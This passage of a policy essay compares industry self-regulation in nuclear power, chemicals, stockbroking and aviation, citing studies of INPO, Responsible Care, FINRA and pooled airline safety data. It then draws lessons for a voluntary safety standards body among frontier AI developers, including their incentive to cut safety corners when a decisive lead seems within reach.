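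The utilities' chief executives founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* notes that they did not wait for the presidential commission's final report on the accident. INPO's first chairman said that each company with a reactor licence was now "a hostage of each other licensee", and Rees titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* after the remark. Federal law also ties the companies together financially. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every other operator must contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor it runs.

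The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each American nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room from experience. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and keeps the grade from the public. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a closed annual meeting, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It is also expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Between visits, operators report failures and mistakes to INPO, which passes the lessons on to the other operators.

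The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant that ignores this pressure. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a blunt letter about its management, and the company's two top executives left within months.

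The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and fewer than two a year a decade later. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for the improvement, but he doesn't think it succeeded alone. In King and Lenox's summary of his argument, INPO had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants, and the tougher rules after the accident. Better control-room design also helped. Every utility joined INPO, so nobody can separate these causes by comparing members with non-members.

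Peer inspection has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had been visiting the plant for years.

### Chemicals and Responsible Care

Chemical companies also organised after a disaster, but they gave nobody the power to punish them. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

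The industry's main American trade association, with about 180 members, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. But each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

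King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used reports that factories must file with the federal government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. To add up emissions of 246 chemicals, they weighted each by how small a spill the law treats as an emergency. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then worked out how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured the difference:

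relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and branch.

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. By this measure, the companies that joined were on average dirtier than those that did not. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry.

In the main comparison, members cut their relative emissions more slowly than other companies did. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak, and the evidence that it helped is weaker. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, and fell faster after 1990, but non-members accounted for the faster progress. The programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.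 Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look worse.

The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method gave an estimate of 0.66, or about 15 per cent on the same baseline. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the estimates from both methods were positive. A company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, so it has more reason to use a rival's advice on preventing explosions than on reducing routine pollution, which mostly harms its neighbours.

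From 2005 the association required outside certification. According to the American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, an accredited auditor visits a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, even though certification appeared to fix the main weakness that King and Lenox had identified. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. The auditors check whether a company has a system for managing safety and pollution, and a company can have a complete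 set of procedures and still emit as much as before.

Responsible Care did help the industry's share prices. Barnett and King measured how chemical companies' share prices moved in the five days after an accident at another company. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1 per cent, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. The loss became negligible once Responsible Care began. The improvement came from accidents at member companies, which now did less damage to the share prices of members and non-members alike.

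Investors may have had good reason to worry less if members were having fewer accidents. But a programme that reassures investors also weakens the pressure that led companies to create it. If a rival's accident no longer harms a company, the company has less reason to insist that the rival improve.

### Stockbrokers and FINRA

American stockbrokers cannot avoid the rules of their industry's self-regulatory body by refusing to join it. This arrangement dates from the 1930s. Congress had let industries write their own codes, but the Supreme Court struck those codes down in 1935 because Congress had given away its power to make law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then worked with brokers on a replacement that became the Maloney Act of 1938, according to the Mercatus Center. The act let brokers form an association to regulate themselves but required it to register with the SEC.

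The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), formed in 2007, is the present version. The SEC approves changes to its rules and hears appeals against its punishments. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* also requires the SEC to publish any application to set up such a body and let the public comment before deciding.

FINRA writes detailed rules on how brokers treat customers, examines their books and collects their reports. Any brokerage firm that deals with the public has to belong, so expulsion puts it out of business. The Heritage Foundation (2017) counts 3,895 member firms and reports that in 2015 FINRA took 1,512 disciplinary actions, imposed $94 million in fines and ordered firms to repay $97 million to investors. The fines average about $24,000 per member firm. Losing its membership would hurt a large bank far more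 than a fine of that size. FINRA can also bar individual brokers from the industry, which gives employees a personal reason to follow the rules.

Despite these powers, FINRA may not protect investors well. Bernard Madoff's firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran an enormous fraud. Neither FINRA nor the SEC, which had received detailed warnings, stopped him before he confessed in December 2008. In 2019 the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found new ones in the industry within a year. Nobody knows how much worse the figures would be without FINRA, because membership is compulsory and there are no outsiders to compare with.

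The Heritage Foundation wants Congress and regulators to reform FINRA, and in *Finra*, InvestmentNews asks who is watching an institution that has grown so large on membership fees and fines. The SEC oversees FINRA, at least in law.

### Airlines and their pooled safety data

In aviation, companies share information that could incriminate them, and the law protects them when they do. Under one programme, American airlines collect data from flight recorders and look for trends, such as pilots repeatedly landing too fast at the same airport. Under another, the Aviation Safety Action Program, pilots, mechanics and other staff report their own mistakes and the hazards they see.

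A pilot who reports misreading an altitude would normally risk punishment. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes official guidance that an aviation reporting programme deals with such problems "through corrective action rather than through punishment or discipline", and that much of the data "would otherwise be unobtainable". The corrective action may be more training for the pilot or a clearer procedure at the airline. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate disregard for safety.

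Airlines also feared that the public, or a lawyer for crash victims, could obtain anything they gave the government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised that this fear was holding the programmes back, and it can now designate information as protected. To do so, according to eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, it must find, among other things, that the information was provided voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, and that disclosing it would make such information harder to collect. A separate federal statute also exempts certain voluntary safety reports from freedom-of-information requests.

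Despite this protection, the FAA may have to hand over information under a subpoena or court order. The Flight Safety Foundation has complained that "prosecutors and courts are not protecting the confidentiality" of voluntary reports, and asked legislatures to intervene before people stop submitting them.

In 2007 the FAA and the industry began combining these sources in a system called ASIAS. According to the NBAA, a business aviation association, ASIAS removes details that identify an operator and lets participants compare their safety record with the industry's. A small airline may have too few flights to notice a rare problem by itself. If the problem occurs once in 100,000 flights, an airline with 20,000 flights a year would see it about once every five years. A pool covering 10 million flights a year would contain about 100 cases from each year.

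Many airlines nonetheless stayed out of the voluntary programmes. In a list of 94 carriers from the FAA (2022), only 16 of the 38 with 15 or fewer aircraft had any voluntary programme. The list must be older than its date, because it includes AirTran, which stopped flying in 2014.

Fatal airline crashes became much rarer in the United States over this period. Better aircraft, training and compulsory rules also contributed, so the decline doesn't show how much pooling data helped. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around the same airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. This danger was visible in the data before the collision, but nobody acted on it in time.

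### The four cases side by side

| | What one firm's accident costs the others | Direct rivalry | Membership | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Contributions to damages, tighter rules | Little at first | Voluntary, but every utility joined | The NRC can close a plant |
| Chemicals | Lower share prices, tighter rules | Strong | Voluntary | Enforces the law, but not the industry's codes |
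| Brokerage | Payments into a fund for customers of failed firms | Strong | Compulsory | The SEC supervises FINRA |
| Aviation | Lost passengers, tighter rules | Strong on fares and routes | Voluntary data programmes | The FAA licenses airlines and sees the data |
| Frontier AI in December 2026 | Damaged reputation, tighter rules | Very strong | Voluntary | The European Commission can order a model off the market, but no federal agency has a standing power to do so |

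AI developers come closest to meeting the condition of shared harm. OpenAI's accident in July 2026 led to calls for rules that would bind all of them. Evidence from other industries suggests that a rival's accident may cost a company more than it gains in new customers. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall. But AI developers have no common fund like the nuclear operators'. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had to split the damages from any member's accident equally, $30 billion of harm would cost each of them $5 billion, so each would have a strong financial reason to ask what the others were doing.

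Rivalry hinders these arrangements less than one might expect. Airlines compete hard and still share safety data, because a report about a confusing runway sign does not help a competitor win passengers. Nuclear power offers a more direct test. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors moved from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity on the open market, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety improved at those plants. INPO and the NRC still monitored them, so her result does not show that a voluntary body could have kept the plants safe alone.

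Compulsory membership solves one problem that defeated Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways in which voluntary schemes fail. In the chemical industry, a company could enjoy the better reputation without joining (free riding), join because it had something to hide (adverse selection), or join and then make little effort (moral hazard). Firms covered by FINRA cannot do the first, because staying out is illegal, and inspection and the threat of expulsion are meant to deal with the other two. An AI developer can still do all three, and the planned standards body could not force it to join.

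A public regulator has been most useful when it knew what the industry knew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act on an assessment by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the FAA helps run the airline programmes. Airlines cooperated on safety with a regulator that could ground them, which weakens the comparison Lehane of OpenAI made when he cited them as competitors that had long worked together on safety. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", since a trade association is badly placed to punish its own members and antitrust law often limits its power to do so.

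AI developers have some advantages over the chemical companies of 1990. Only a handful are at the frontier, and small groups can more easily notice who is not contributing. OpenAI has let outside assessors examine models before release, while Responsible Care began with companies grading themselves. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, which gives developers a small part of the protection airlines have.

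### When a lead could be decisive

None of the four industries offers a prize as large as the one some AI developers think they are racing for. The owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour would gain about $10 million in sales by skipping a ten-day repair, but would lose about $350 million if the NRC then closed the plant for a year. A 3 per cent chance of being caught is enough to make the repair worthwhile, even before counting the risk of an accident.

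Suppose an AI developer believes that skipping a three-month safety delay would give it an extra 5 per cent chance of a permanent lead worth $1 trillion, an expected gain of $50 billion. If the company's annual revenue is $50 billion, the largest European fine would take back only 3 per cent of that gain. Even losing a full year's revenue would cancel the gain only if the company were certain to be caught. FINRA's threat of expulsion works because no broker expects one good quarter to eliminate all its competitors.

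The same fear makes it harder to share information. An airline can describe a near miss without giving away a competitive advantage, but an AI developer that warns others about an unreleased model can reveal its own progress.

A lead in AI may not be decisive. If the leading companies stay as close together as they have been, one that cheats would gain only a few months' advantage, and the experience of airlines and brokers becomes a better guide to how they will behave. But company leaders who expect AI to start improving itself quickly have a reason to break an agreement, even if they turn out to be wrong.

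### What the cases predict

If the planned standards body opens without government backing, Responsible Care is the closest precedent. Developers would probably join, publish policies and pass audits, but their models might be no safer than non-members' models. Outside auditors would help only if they tested the models and the security around them, rather than checking that each company had the right procedures. The body might also reassure investors and politicians enough to delay stronger rules.

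Joint work on accidents should do better than joint promises of restraint. Chemical companies seem to have learned from one another how to prevent explosions, and airlines have pooled reports for years, because a company that learns a safety lesson can benefit from it immediately. AI developers are likely to keep exchanging jailbreaks and defences for the same reason. They will probably report fewer of their own serious failures unless the law protects those reports, as it does in aviation. Smaller developers will be slower to take part, as small airlines were.

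Confidential inspection by rivals' experts has worked in nuclear power, and it could work in AI if a regulator could see the results and stop a company that ignored them. A voluntary body would be most likely to fail when one member believed it was about to take a permanent lead. The other industries offer little guidance on that, because none of their members ever had such a lead within reach.
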